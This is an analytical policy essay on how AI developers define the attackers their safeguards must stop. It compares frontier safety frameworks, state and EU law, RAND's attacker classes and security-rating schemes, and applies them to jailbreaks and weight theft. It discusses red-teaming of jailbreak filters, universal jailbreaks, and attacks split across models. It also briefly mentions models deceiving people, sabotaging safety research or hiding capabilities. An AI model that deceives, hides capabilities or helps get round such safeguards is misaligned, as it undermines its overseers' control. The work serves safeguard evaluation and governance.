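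Anthropic has to hold such a review in only two cases. In the first, a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and the public version also leaves out too much for readers to meaningfully judge its conclusions. In the second, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for a review. A model that is very dangerous in biology but mediocre at AI research doesn't fall under the first case, even if Anthropic removes everything about the attackers from the public report.

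Neither case applied in August, as far as the public record shows. Anthropic said that its models had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and The Next Web reported that the Trust had not asked for a review. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the Trust should at least ask next time. He also found it odd that the report's core threat models leave out cyberattacks. That omission matters for attacker labels because Anthropic's most specific public description of a jailbreaker comes from a system card and concerns its cyber classifiers. It describes top red-team experts who attack for several days. A review limited to the risk report's core threats might not cover that description.

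Anthropic has also let outsiders review its work when the policy didn't seem to require it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research. Anthropic gave METR non-public material, and METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. METR (2026) then published an updated review covering changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

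METR's review is good evidence that an outside reviewer can see confidential material and still publish an unwelcome verdict on whether the evidence supports a claim. But the section it reviewed concerned what models can do in a laboratory, and Anthropic has defined its threshold for automated research at length, so METR could find the argument weak without knowing who counts as a "well-resourced" attacker.

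The weapons sections depend much more on attacker labels. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has published a report on one of Anthropic's recent risk reports. But Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of its judgement that Mythos 5.1 couldn't give a well-resourced team the expertise the team lacked, although it had let outsiders examine a near-final version of the model for other risks. That judgement rests largely on the opinions of a few experts, so an outside assessor would have had plenty to examine.

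*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says the risk reports make Anthropic more transparent but still rely largely on self-reporting. The Responsible Scaling Officer still decides how to interpret the policy, so a reviewer who interprets "relatively small" differently can only disagree in public.

Google's and OpenAI's frameworks appear to contain no comparable promise of a regular outside compliance review. OpenAI says it will work with third parties to stress-test its safeguards if it decides that a deployment warrants it and good testing is available. Those tests could produce excellent evidence of how strong a filter is, but nobody could judge whether the filter passed until OpenAI said which "malicious users" it has to stop.

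### Scores for twelve frameworks

A wider survey found the same difficulty across the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company on each criterion, they gave a score, the supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

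Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best-scoring company's practice on each criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Best existing practices combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

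The 54% figure suggests that better frameworks are already possible, since some company has published each of the practices behind it. A developer that adopted its rivals' best governance practices would give an auditor many procedures to check, covering who decides, who advises and who audits. Risk analysis includes saying how much risk is acceptable and turning that into measurable limits, and in this area even the combined best practices reach only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, often because it relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Borrowing from competitors would therefore do much less to give the auditor a standard to check the evidence against.

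Stelling and colleagues conclude that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do, assess whether its planned response is adequate, or determine whether it has kept its word. They suggest that current frameworks may work better for a company's own planning than for holding it to account. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" contribute to this, because a company that promised only to consider a pause can't easily break its promise. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero for involving internal audit.

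A low score partly measures how far a framework is from one group's ideal, because the criteria follow an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos is also an author of the scoring study. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement, that they checked whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that companies may do more or less than they write down. Anthropic and Google have since revised their frameworks.

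A high score doesn't guarantee a clear attacker label either, since Anthropic came first while its policy still contained the disputed footnote on insiders.

### Would better audits help?

Aidan Homewood and colleagues (2025) propose in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that an independent party should regularly assess whether a company is complying with its own framework. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company. They also warn that a review takes money and staff time, might leak sensitive information, and could damage the company's reputation if the result is bad. They give options from minimalist to comprehensive for each design choice, such as who does the review and how much of it to publish.

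A compliance reviewer checks a company against its own text, so she can't settle what the text leaves undefined. She has no good way to decide whether Google has kept a commitment that refers to "low to medium resourced actors". Marking it as impossible to determine may be the most useful thing she could do. If reviewers had to publish a list of the commitments they couldn't assess, developers would have a reason to clarify them, and readers could stop mistaking a clean procedural review for evidence that the safeguards work.

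In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026) call for deeper inspection. They define auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using secure access to non-public information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how rigorous an audit was, ranging from time-limited audits of a particular system to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

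Higher levels would help with privately defined labels, because the auditor could find the definition and check that nobody had changed it after seeing the test results. They would also help expose a staged or selective red-team report. They wouldn't help if nobody at the company had ever decided what "relatively small teams" meant.

If an outside body published a standard that defined attackers, an auditor could use the other half of the definition and evaluate the safeguards against that standard instead of the developer's label. The audit would no longer check whether the developer kept its promise, but the auditor could still tell the public which attackers the safeguards stop, in the same terms for every company.

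### California's law and the wording of a promise

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The state's Attorney General enforces the law. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

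SB 53 doesn't require developers to define their attackers. Developers must describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities and how they secure unreleased weights against "internal or external parties", a phrase that covers everyone. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the threshold requirement among the amendments to the bill. The law is much more exact about harm than about who causes it, and uses the same limits as OpenAI's compliance document, 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

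SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, came closer to requiring definitions. It would have made developers state the requirements of their safety protocols objectively and in enough detail for a third party to easily check whether the developers had followed them. This test would have covered any attacker label that a requirement depended on. SB 53 contains no similar test.

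The ban on misleading statements may not fill the gap. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk or whether they comply with their frameworks, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer announces that its safeguards stop "low to medium resourced actors", and a group with $300,000 then defeats them. To prove the statement false, the Attorney General would have to show that the label covered the group. The developer could reply that it considered $300,000 a lot of money, and that reply might be sincere and reasonable.

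If investigators found an internal threat model that put the limit for "medium" at $1 million, however, the developer's public claim would be false by its own definition. SB 53 lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets and security, but requires them to keep the unredacted information for five years, so a private definition could become evidence. A company that never wrote down a definition would leave no such evidence, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against writing one.

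### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent complaint under the law depended on unclear wording, though the wording did not concern attackers. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and said it was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity in its framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. Those safeguards were meant to stop the model itself from misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do.

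OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model.

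The dispute was about whether the framework contained the extra condition and whether the model met it. On the first question, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". On the second, OpenAI relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its internal experts, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

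Attacker labels could be unclear in two ways. A reader may not know whether a safeguard has to stop insiders at all and, even after that is settled, may not know whether a particular person is an insider. Similarly, even if a court had accepted OpenAI's reading in full, someone would still have had to decide how much independent work counts as "long-range".

OpenAI explained which reading of its framework it intended in the same release that depended on that reading. This makes the framework hard to enforce. Either OpenAI was only clarifying the text and had been following it all along, or it had changed its commitments. In the second case, SB 53 matters, because it requires developers to publish material modifications with a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened when the original text supports both readings. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have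 fixed unclear rules before the release, and that seems right, since a reading published in advance can't have been chosen to suit the model.

The complaint produced no public answer to any of this at the time. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires only that a company adopt a plan of its own choosing, be honest about it and change it when necessary.

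It is hard to say how a court would treat an undefined attacker label. In contract disputes, judges often interpret an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, and a developer can write its framework clearly. This approach would give developers a strong incentive to define their labels. But judges also tend to be reluctant to punish someone under an unclear rule. Vague wording would then offer some protection, and a company with a promise as precise as Magic's three months and $1 million would face more legal risk than one that promised to stop "malicious users".

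### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 required developers to describe protections against unauthorised access and misuse, "including by sophisticated actors". This would have put into law the same undefined adjective that companies use in their frameworks. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's law. As in California, a developer has to write down its approach and follow it, but doesn't have to define the attackers in it.

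Illinois adds a duty to undergo audits, starting in 2028. These audits could provide regular examination by someone who doesn't have to wait for a complaint, which California's law lacks. An auditor with access to internal threat models could also find definitions that aren't public. But if the auditor only checks whether a developer followed its own framework, undefined labels will limit the audit as they limit any other compliance review.

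The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a definition. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory must set a security goal that specifies the threat actors its protections are meant to stop, taking into account its models' current and expected capabilities. The goal must include non-state external threats, insider threats and any other attackers the company expects.

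A developer therefore can't satisfy the code by listing encryption and staff training without saying which attackers they are meant to stop. It is less clear how much detail "specifies" requires. Google recommends security against "well-resourced non-state external actors" and "insider threats", which closely matches the code's two compulsory categories. But an inspector can't tell from that wording whether a criminal gang with government contracts counts as non-state, or whether a technician at a partner's data centre counts as an insider.

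The duty to specify attackers also applies only to security, which mainly means protecting the weights. For jailbreaks, the code requires safeguards that are robust under adversarial pressure but doesn't specify who the attackers are. It does call for capability tests that reflect how much the relevant misusers could realistically get out of a model. To show that its tests do this, a company would probably have to describe those misusers, and it could then use the same description to test its safeguards.

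The EU's AI Office is more likely than the public to find out what the labels mean. Signatories send the office their frameworks and model reports, while the public may see only summaries. Signatories must also regularly assess whether they are following their framework and whether it is adequate. The European Commission, which includes the office, can demand further documents from a developer. If Google's reference scenarios describe the "low to medium resourced actors" in detail, the office can ask to see them.

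The office could also decide what "specifies" means in practice. It could ask two inspectors to read a company's security goal and separately sort the same twenty invented attackers into those the company promises to stop and those it doesn't. If their lists differ, the office could send the goal back to the company.

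## How do other fields define an attacker so that a defence can be tested?

Ben Buchanan's 2017 paper for the Belfer Center, *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations*, shows how loosely people in cybersecurity use the word "sophisticated". In 2015 the British telecoms company TalkTalk called one of its breaches "sophisticated and coordinated". At least one of its breaches that year relied on SQL injection, an old technique that basic precautions block, and police arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old. The same year, the security firm Kaspersky used the same adjective for a group it named Equation, which was probably part of the US National Security Agency. Equation could hide code in the built-in software of hard drives from 12 manufacturers, where it survived even when the disk was wiped.

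Victims and security firms both have reasons to exaggerate an attacker's skill. A company that admits to skipping basic precautions looks careless and weakens its insurance claim, while security firms attract attention by describing formidable enemies. Axios' *The myth of the sophisticated hacker* (2019) includes a hamburger chain and a high school with 1,200 students among the victims that blamed "sophisticated" hackers, though some victims were right.

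Buchanan also complains that people often infer sophistication from success. An AI developer whose safeguard failed would have the same motive to do so.

He suggests judging an operation by how the intruders worked. Six of his criteria, which he takes from the former NSA operator David Aitel, are technical, including where the intruders got their tools, how much they tested them, and how well they kept one operation from exposing another. He adds speed, mistakes and the ambition of the mission. TalkTalk's intruders succeeded, but they rank near the bottom on almost all of these criteria.

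Buchanan also distinguishes sophisticated actors from sophisticated operations. A capable agency has good reason to use the simplest tool that will work, because public tools are cheap and make the culprit harder to identify. Researchers think Equation used its hard-drive technique only about five times. A label such as "state actor" therefore doesn't specify how hard the state is trying, and a company that blocks an intelligence agency's phishing email hasn't shown that it can stop the agency.

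### Official scales that use only words

SP 800-30, the 2012 guide to risk assessment from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts adversaries into five levels of capability but describes them in terms that can't be measured. Adversaries at the top level have a "very sophisticated" level of expertise and are "well-resourced", while those one level down are "sophisticated" and have "significant" resources. NIST gives the top level a score of 10 and the next a score of 8, but an assessor has to choose between these descriptions before assigning a score. Two assessors would agree that an intelligence agency ranks above a teenager, yet they could easily place the same criminal gang at different levels.

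STIX, a format for sharing reports about cyber threats, does better because it describes what attackers can do. The standards body OASIS (2025) defines seven levels of sophistication in it, from "none" to "strategic". An "intermediate" attacker uses existing toolkits well and is about as skilled as an IT professional. An "advanced" attacker can write new tools, but only for flaws that are already public. An "expert" can also attack flaws that nobody has reported. An analyst who has recovered an intruder's code could often use it to choose between these levels.

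The scale is less helpful for designing a test because it contains no hours, budgets or team sizes. A tester could hire the right expert and still not know whether she should work for a day or a year.

STIX has a separate scale for resources. In an earlier version of the standard, reproduced in *Threat Actor Sophistication*, OASIS explains that a brilliant attacker may have very little money, while a clumsy one may have the backing of an organised crime ring. Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart of MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, found a similar problem with another scale. In *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?*, they rate adversaries by capability, intent and targeting, and note that many show a mixture of levels. Organisations handle such cases differently.

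### RAND's five classes of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes attackers mostly with quantities instead of adjectives. Its five classes of operational capacity (OC) each describe a reference operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
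| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, but no access to the target |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, but no access to the target |
| OC3: insiders | Much less expertise than the syndicates | No figure | Much less than the syndicates | Significant access to sensitive resources |
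| OC4: standard operations by leading institutions | 100, from a range of relevant professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

A class covers operations that are roughly as capable as its reference operation or less so. The four engineers with $300,000 from the first section, who might or might not count as "well-resourced", therefore belong in OC3. They exceed OC2 in both people and money, but fall short of OC3's reference operation of ten professionals with $1 million. RAND also accounts for Buchanan's distinction by classifying operations, so an intelligence agency can mount an OC4 operation against one target and reserve its OC5 effort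 for a handful of others.

Each class has a matching security level. A system at SL1 can "likely thwart" OC1 attempts, and one at SL3 can likely thwart OC3 attempts. A system at SL4 can likely thwart most OC4 operations, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations. RAND quantifies the attackers but sets no success rate for the defence, and its wording becomes more cautious as the attackers get stronger. An auditor who knew exactly what an OC3 attack looked like would still have to decide whether a system that failed to stop one in five such attacks had reached SL3.

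To work out what each level requires, RAND asked security experts to rate how feasible 38 attack methods were for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. It assigned the defences against each method mainly to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. The scores are rough summaries of opinion, since many experts gave comments or ranges instead of numbers.

One weakness RAND warns about is that it combined skill, money, staff, infrastructure and access into a single scale, which works poorly for an attacker with an unusual mix of them. For example, a brilliant attacker working alone with $2,000 has an OC1 or OC2 budget but perhaps OC4 skills. RAND advises readers to find the best fit and adjust, but two readers may adjust differently.

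OC3 is an especially mixed category. RAND put insiders and criminal gangs together because defending against them costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap. A company could stop every gang and still fall short of SL3 because a disgruntled researcher could steal the weights. At SL2, a company doesn't have to stop insiders at all, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Anyone who borrows one of these labels needs to say how much of RAND's meaning they are keeping. Google only partly does this when it adopts RAND's goals without its benchmarks.

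RAND's feasibility scores are also for a single operation, so they understate the danger from a group that keeps trying. A state can also reuse a technique it has already paid for, so its next attack may cost far less than the budget in the table.

The experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

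RAND's July 2026 sequel, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), keeps the attacker classes unchanged but splits the security levels into two sets. WSL1 to WSL5 are for protecting weights, and ISL1 to ISL5 are for protecting "insights", the techniques and know-how behind a model. An attacker who can't copy the weights may still be able to steal the insights, and a company might reasonably want WSL4 and only ISL2. The attacker in a promise of "SL4" is as clear as before, but it is now unclear whether the promise covers weights, insights or both.

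The experts consulted for the sequel thought that even OC1 attackers could use some methods, such as using exposed passwords or exploiting badly configured systems. These methods depend mainly on the defender's mistakes, so a weak attacker can beat a defence built for strong ones. The contractor platforms that lacked Anthropic's bioweapon filters could have allowed this.

The attacker at the top of the scale is well defined, but no laboratory can assemble 1,000 people with knowledge years ahead of the public and let them work for several years to test a defence. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, instead uses RAND's OC5 figures as its threat model and sets out controls for that level, such as a network with no outside connections, two-person approval for critical operations, and a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines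 that hold the weights.

An inspector can check whether these controls are in place, but must still rely on expert judgement about whether they would stop an OC5 operation. Thiergart and colleagues also leave large questions open, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

### Scoring an attack

Laboratories that evaluate products under the Common Criteria, an international security standard for smartcards, firewalls and the like, start from the attack instead of the attacker. When an evaluator finds a vulnerability, she scores what it would take to exploit it on five factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. The total is called the attack potential.

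These are the points in version 3.1 of the evaluation manual that accompanies the standard:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
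| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several kinds of custom-made 9 |

The total gives the level of attacker who could carry out the attack:

| Total | Attack potential needed |
|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate |
| 20–24 | High |
| 25 or more | Beyond High |

In an invented example, a hardware expert (6 points) spends three weeks (4) attacking a small encrypted storage box. She needs a technical manual that the maker gives only to business partners under a confidentiality agreement (3), a few hours alone with the box (1), and a specialised device for measuring its power use (4). The total is 18, which makes this a Moderate attack.

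The box would fail because of this attack if the maker had claimed that it resists Moderate attackers, but not if the maker had claimed only that it resists Enhanced-Basic ones. The laboratory and the maker might still disagree about whether the woman is an expert or only proficient, but anyone can see that calling her proficient would lower the total to 15, which is still Moderate. The same dispute would matter more for an attack that scored 14, because a lower score could move it out of Moderate.

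The points also put skill, time and other resources on one scale, which RAND's classes do not. Moving from proficient to expert adds three points, the same as taking two months instead of one. A highly skilled attacker working alone with no money can also be scored. Specialists set the point values by agreement, and a total of 18 does not mean an attack is twice as difficult as one that scores 9.

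A pass is weaker evidence than a fail, because the evaluator may have overlooked an easier attack, but the level still fixes in advance which discovered attacks count. The developer and the critic in the third section agreed about the filter's strength but disagreed about the meaning of "persistent". With a level to set, they would have had to agree before the test on how many hours the attacker gets.

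The general method isn't tied to any technology, as EURO-MILS explains in its *Addendum to CEM*, and specialists adapt it for particular products. An especially useful adaptation comes from the smartcard industry, where the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) tells evaluators to score finding an attack separately from exploiting it, and then add the two scores. The scores can be very different, for example when an attack that was hard to find becomes easy to exploit because somebody has published a script online.

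Suppose the expert posts a program that automates the attack on the storage box. A layman with no inside knowledge could then carry it out in less than a day, using the measuring device and a few hours' access to the box. The attack would now score 5, so the box would no longer resist even Basic attackers, although the box itself hasn't changed.

The European standard EN 17640 lets a certification scheme limit the evaluation by planning a test of fixed length, with defined skill levels for the evaluators and an estimate of the work for each task, according to iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022). This makes tests easier to compare, since a laboratory can't make a product look stronger by using less skilled evaluators or giving them less time.

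### Fifteen minutes with a drill

Ratings for safes specify the tools and time allowed for an attack. UL, an American testing organisation, rates a safe TL-15 if its testers can't open the door, or cut a hole of six square inches through it, in 15 minutes with common hand tools, portable drills and similar equipment. TL-30 allows 30 minutes and adds tools such as power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. TRTL-30 also adds cutting torches. Only time spent working on the safe counts towards the limit, and the testers can study its design beforehand.

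European ratings for doors and windows, under the standard EN 1627, follow the same pattern:

| Class | Main tools | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| RC2 | Simple hand tools, such as a screwdriver, pliers and wedges | 3 minutes |
| RC3 | Also a crowbar | 5 minutes |
| RC4 | Also a hammer, axe, saws and a cordless drill | 10 minutes |
| RC5 | Also electric tools, such as an angle grinder | 15 minutes |
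| RC6 | Also more powerful electric tools | 20 minutes |

The tester uses the listed tools on the door, times the attack and sees whether the door opens, so nobody has to decide whether a burglar is "well-resourced". Skill is the least exact part of the method, but the testers are professionals who know how doors fail, so most burglars would probably do worse.

Even a three-minute rating is useful, because the owner can combine it with other facts. A shopkeeper whose alarm brings a guard in eight minutes can see that an RC2 door is too weak and that an RC4 door leaves a little time to spare. The rating doesn't cover a burglar who has all weekend or an employee who knows the combination.

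Anthropic expects its cyber classifiers to survive several days of attack by top experts. Like a safe rating, this gives a level of skill and a rough time. But it doesn't list the attackers' tools or define what counts as a break-in, as the six-square-inch hole does for safes, so the UK AI Security Institute's results could count as either a success or a failure.

### The attackers that nuclear plants must expect

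A country can also define an attacker precisely and keep most of the definition secret. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires nuclear power plants to defend against a "design basis threat", which the public regulation describes in outline. The attackers are well trained and willing to kill or die, and they may come in one group or several. They can have automatic weapons, explosives and inside help. Operators must also prepare for vehicle bombs, malicious insiders and cyberattacks.

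The regulation omits the number of attackers, their exact weapons and the size of the bomb, but plant operators and NRC inspectors have those details. In the terms of the first section, the threat is privately defined but auditable.

At least once every three years, a mock attack force with the characteristics in the secret definition tries to get into each plant. The guards must keep the attackers from reaching a set of equipment whose destruction could damage the reactor's fuel. If the attackers reach it, the operator can't argue that there were too many of them, because the NRC had already set the number to expect. The definition also limits what the operator must defend against. Under a separate rule, plants need not defend themselves against an attack by an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government.

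This makes it possible to check a plant's defences, but the check is less reliable if the mock attack is unrealistic. In 2003 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the NRC's exercises were infrequent and unrealistic. Plants had added guards or barriers for the exercises, the mock attackers had no training in terrorist tactics, and some of their weapons were unrealistic. The NRC then redesigned the programme, but in 2004 critics objected that the company supplying the new mock attackers also supplied the guards at many of the plants, so it was partly testing its own work.

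The definition has also had critics. In a 2006 review, GAO found the NRC's process for revising it generally logical, but noted that NRC staff had changed their draft after hearing from the nuclear industry. This made it appear that the NRC had based some changes on what the industry thought it could reasonably defend against instead of on the threat. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, advocacy groups argued that the attacking force was too small and that the NRC should have included attacks by aircraft. The NRC answered that stopping aircraft was the government's job, and that it had other ways to limit the damage.

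Outsiders can't judge the argument about numbers because the numbers are secret. The definition can still be used to identify a plant that falls short of the NRC's requirement, but the public has to trust the NRC that the requirement is high enough. AI developers currently have even more control over their requirements than the nuclear industry did, since they write the definitions themselves. RAND studied compliance regimes in sectors such as nuclear, chemicals and health care, and found that security requirements are only one of four essential elements, along with capable institutions, verification and enforcement.

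### Where the methods fit language models badly

There is demand for something similar in AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists the ten areas of AI security work that leaders from industry, government and civil society identified as most cost-effective. Specifications for red-teaming calibrated to particular adversaries ranked second, and a standard vocabulary ranked ninth. The existing methods can supply much of this. They are especially useful for weight security, where an attacker has to break into a company much as other thieves do, but they are harder to apply to jailbreaks.

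Three minutes of resistance protects a shop because a burglar who is still at the door when the guard arrives faces prison, whereas most people who fail to jailbreak a chatbot can try again. If a chatbot were rated "40 hours" in the way safes are rated, the rating would therefore need to specify whether one person spends the 40 hours or 1,000 people can each spend that long and share what they learn. By contrast, a nuclear plant's mock attackers get only a few tries, and RAND's classes describe a single operation.

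The Common Criteria's "window of opportunity" factor was designed for products that attackers may struggle to reach. Anyone can reach a public chatbot, so the factor would usually add no points. Identity checks and account bans can make access more expensive, as the third section showed, but the manual defines "easy" and "difficult" by how long an attacker needs the product and how many copies the attack requires. An AI version would have to count accounts and attempts instead.

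GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips and devices, notes that remote attacks matter much more than physical ones for connected devices. Manufacturers also patch these devices regularly, whereas smartcards often cannot be updated. A language model's filters can also change after testing. A developer may strengthen or weaken them several times within months, so an old rating could be too high or too low. GlobalPlatform also lists attacks in several parts among the things that evaluators have not really considered. A person who asks one model for the innocent half of a plan and another for the rest is making this kind of attack.

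Techniques also spread with no effort. A burglar who has opened one safe needs nearly as long to open the next identical one, but a universal jailbreak may take an expert 40 hours to find and everyone else ten seconds to paste. The smartcard method scores finding an attack and using it separately, but then adds the two scores, which hides this difference. For example, an invented jailbreak that scores 20 points to find and none to use has the same total as one that scores 10 for each. Any novice can use the first once it appears on a forum, but most novices will fail to use the second. GlobalPlatform calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic", and for jailbreaks the score for use probably matters more than the total.

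RAND's classes have the same gap, since they describe the people who steal a model's weights but not those who later use a leaked copy. Nuclear security has no close equivalent to a leaked model, because other groups can't copy what one group gains from a successful attack on a plant.

AI also makes attackers more capable. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* says that the most advanced agents can now perform complex cybersecurity tasks without help, and that Claude Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The American think tank IFP, in its proposal for a national effort to reach SL5, expects AI models to strengthen adversaries that have few resources.

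AI agents make RAND's definitions harder to apply. One person with limited security training might have a week to spare and $1,000 to spend on an AI agent that works as well as several professionals. She fits OC1 if testers count people, days and dollars. But OC1 includes only operations roughly comparable to what such a person could do, and in 2024 RAND probably had in mind a person without such an agent. Judged by results, she might belong in OC2 or OC3. If two testers classify her differently, one will report that amateurs can steal the weights and the other that only professionals can. The July 2026 sequel doesn't resolve this because it left the class definitions unchanged.

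The same change is easier to see in the points table. If an AI agent replaced the hardware expert in the original attack on the storage box and finished in three days instead of three weeks, the expertise score would fall from 6 to 0 and the time score from 4 to 1. The total would drop from 18 to 9, and the attack would go from Moderate to Basic. An evaluator could see which factors changed and rate the product again, but a certificate issued the year before would be misleading.

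Safe and door standards offer a partial answer because they list the attacker's tools. If burglars start using better cordless grinders, the standards committee can add one to the test kit. Testers of AI safeguards could likewise name the models that the attacker is allowed to use, as Anthropic did when it built its automated attacker on Claude Opus 4.7. That list may need updating within months, though, because models go out of date much faster than tools such as crowbars, which stay representative for decades.

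## Are there good reasons to leave attacker labels vague?

A developer might wonder whether a detailed description of an attacker is worth writing, since any list of the AI models the attacker may use will need updating within months. It might also worry about who will read the description, including attackers and lawyers. Some of these worries are reasons to keep a definition private, but fewer are reasons not to write one.

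### Writing for models that don't exist yet

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards it will then need. There are some grounds for this caution, because language models were essentially chat programs when Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, and they can now browse the web, run code and carry out long series of actions. If a 2023 definition had given an attacker 40 hours, that would have meant 40 hours of typing, but an AI agent could now make thousands of attempts in that time.

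Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, similarly concluded from the 2025 dispute over cloud companies that so much specific detail was probably unwise, because it is hard to know in advance which details will help reduce risk. A company that has promised to stop espionage teams, but is mainly worried about terrorists, may have to spend money defending against espionage rather than terrorism to keep its promise.

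Instead of leaving a label vague, a developer can date its definition and revise it in public, as Anthropic did twice in 2026 with its threshold for automated AI research. But revision can be slow and draw criticism. Karnofsky says he pushed for the new policy for about a year, and he complains that people treat any loosening as dishonourable instead of asking whether the new rule is better. People have some reason to be suspicious when a company changes a definition eight days before it launches a model, as Anthropic did with its footnote on insiders.

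A developer could reduce that suspicion by reporting the results of the first test after a change under both the old and new definitions. If the safeguards pass under both, the change did not affect the result. If they pass only under the new one, readers know the change determined the result and can judge the reasons for it.

Anthropic's statement about advance detail also concerns tests and safeguards, not attackers. In an appendix, Anthropic says it found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" for future models. It prefers to specify what sort of argument a developer should make, and "what sorts of actors it should address". A developer that wants freedom to choose its safeguards has more need to specify the attacker, because an auditor no longer has a fixed list of controls to check against.

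In a single revision in October 2024, Anthropic both made its requirements for ASL-3 safeguards less prescriptive and clarified which attackers the ASL-3 security standard covered.

Uncertainty is a better reason to leave attacker labels vague for distant models than for current ones. Anthropic defined its early safety levels in detail and deliberately left the later ones largely undefined because the models they applied to were several generations away, which seems reasonable. But a developer that has tested a released model's safeguards has already hired particular people to attack them for a particular length of time. It can write down why it chose those people and that much time, even if it expects to choose differently next year.

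### What attackers could learn

If a developer announces that its filters withstand one skilled person for 40 hours, someone who has made no progress after 35 hours might keep going for another week instead of giving up. A list of excluded attackers could be even more useful to a thief. A foreign intelligence service could learn from Anthropic's 2025 footnote that the company didn't claim to be protected against employees with access to the systems that process its weights, and could then look for such an employee to bribe.

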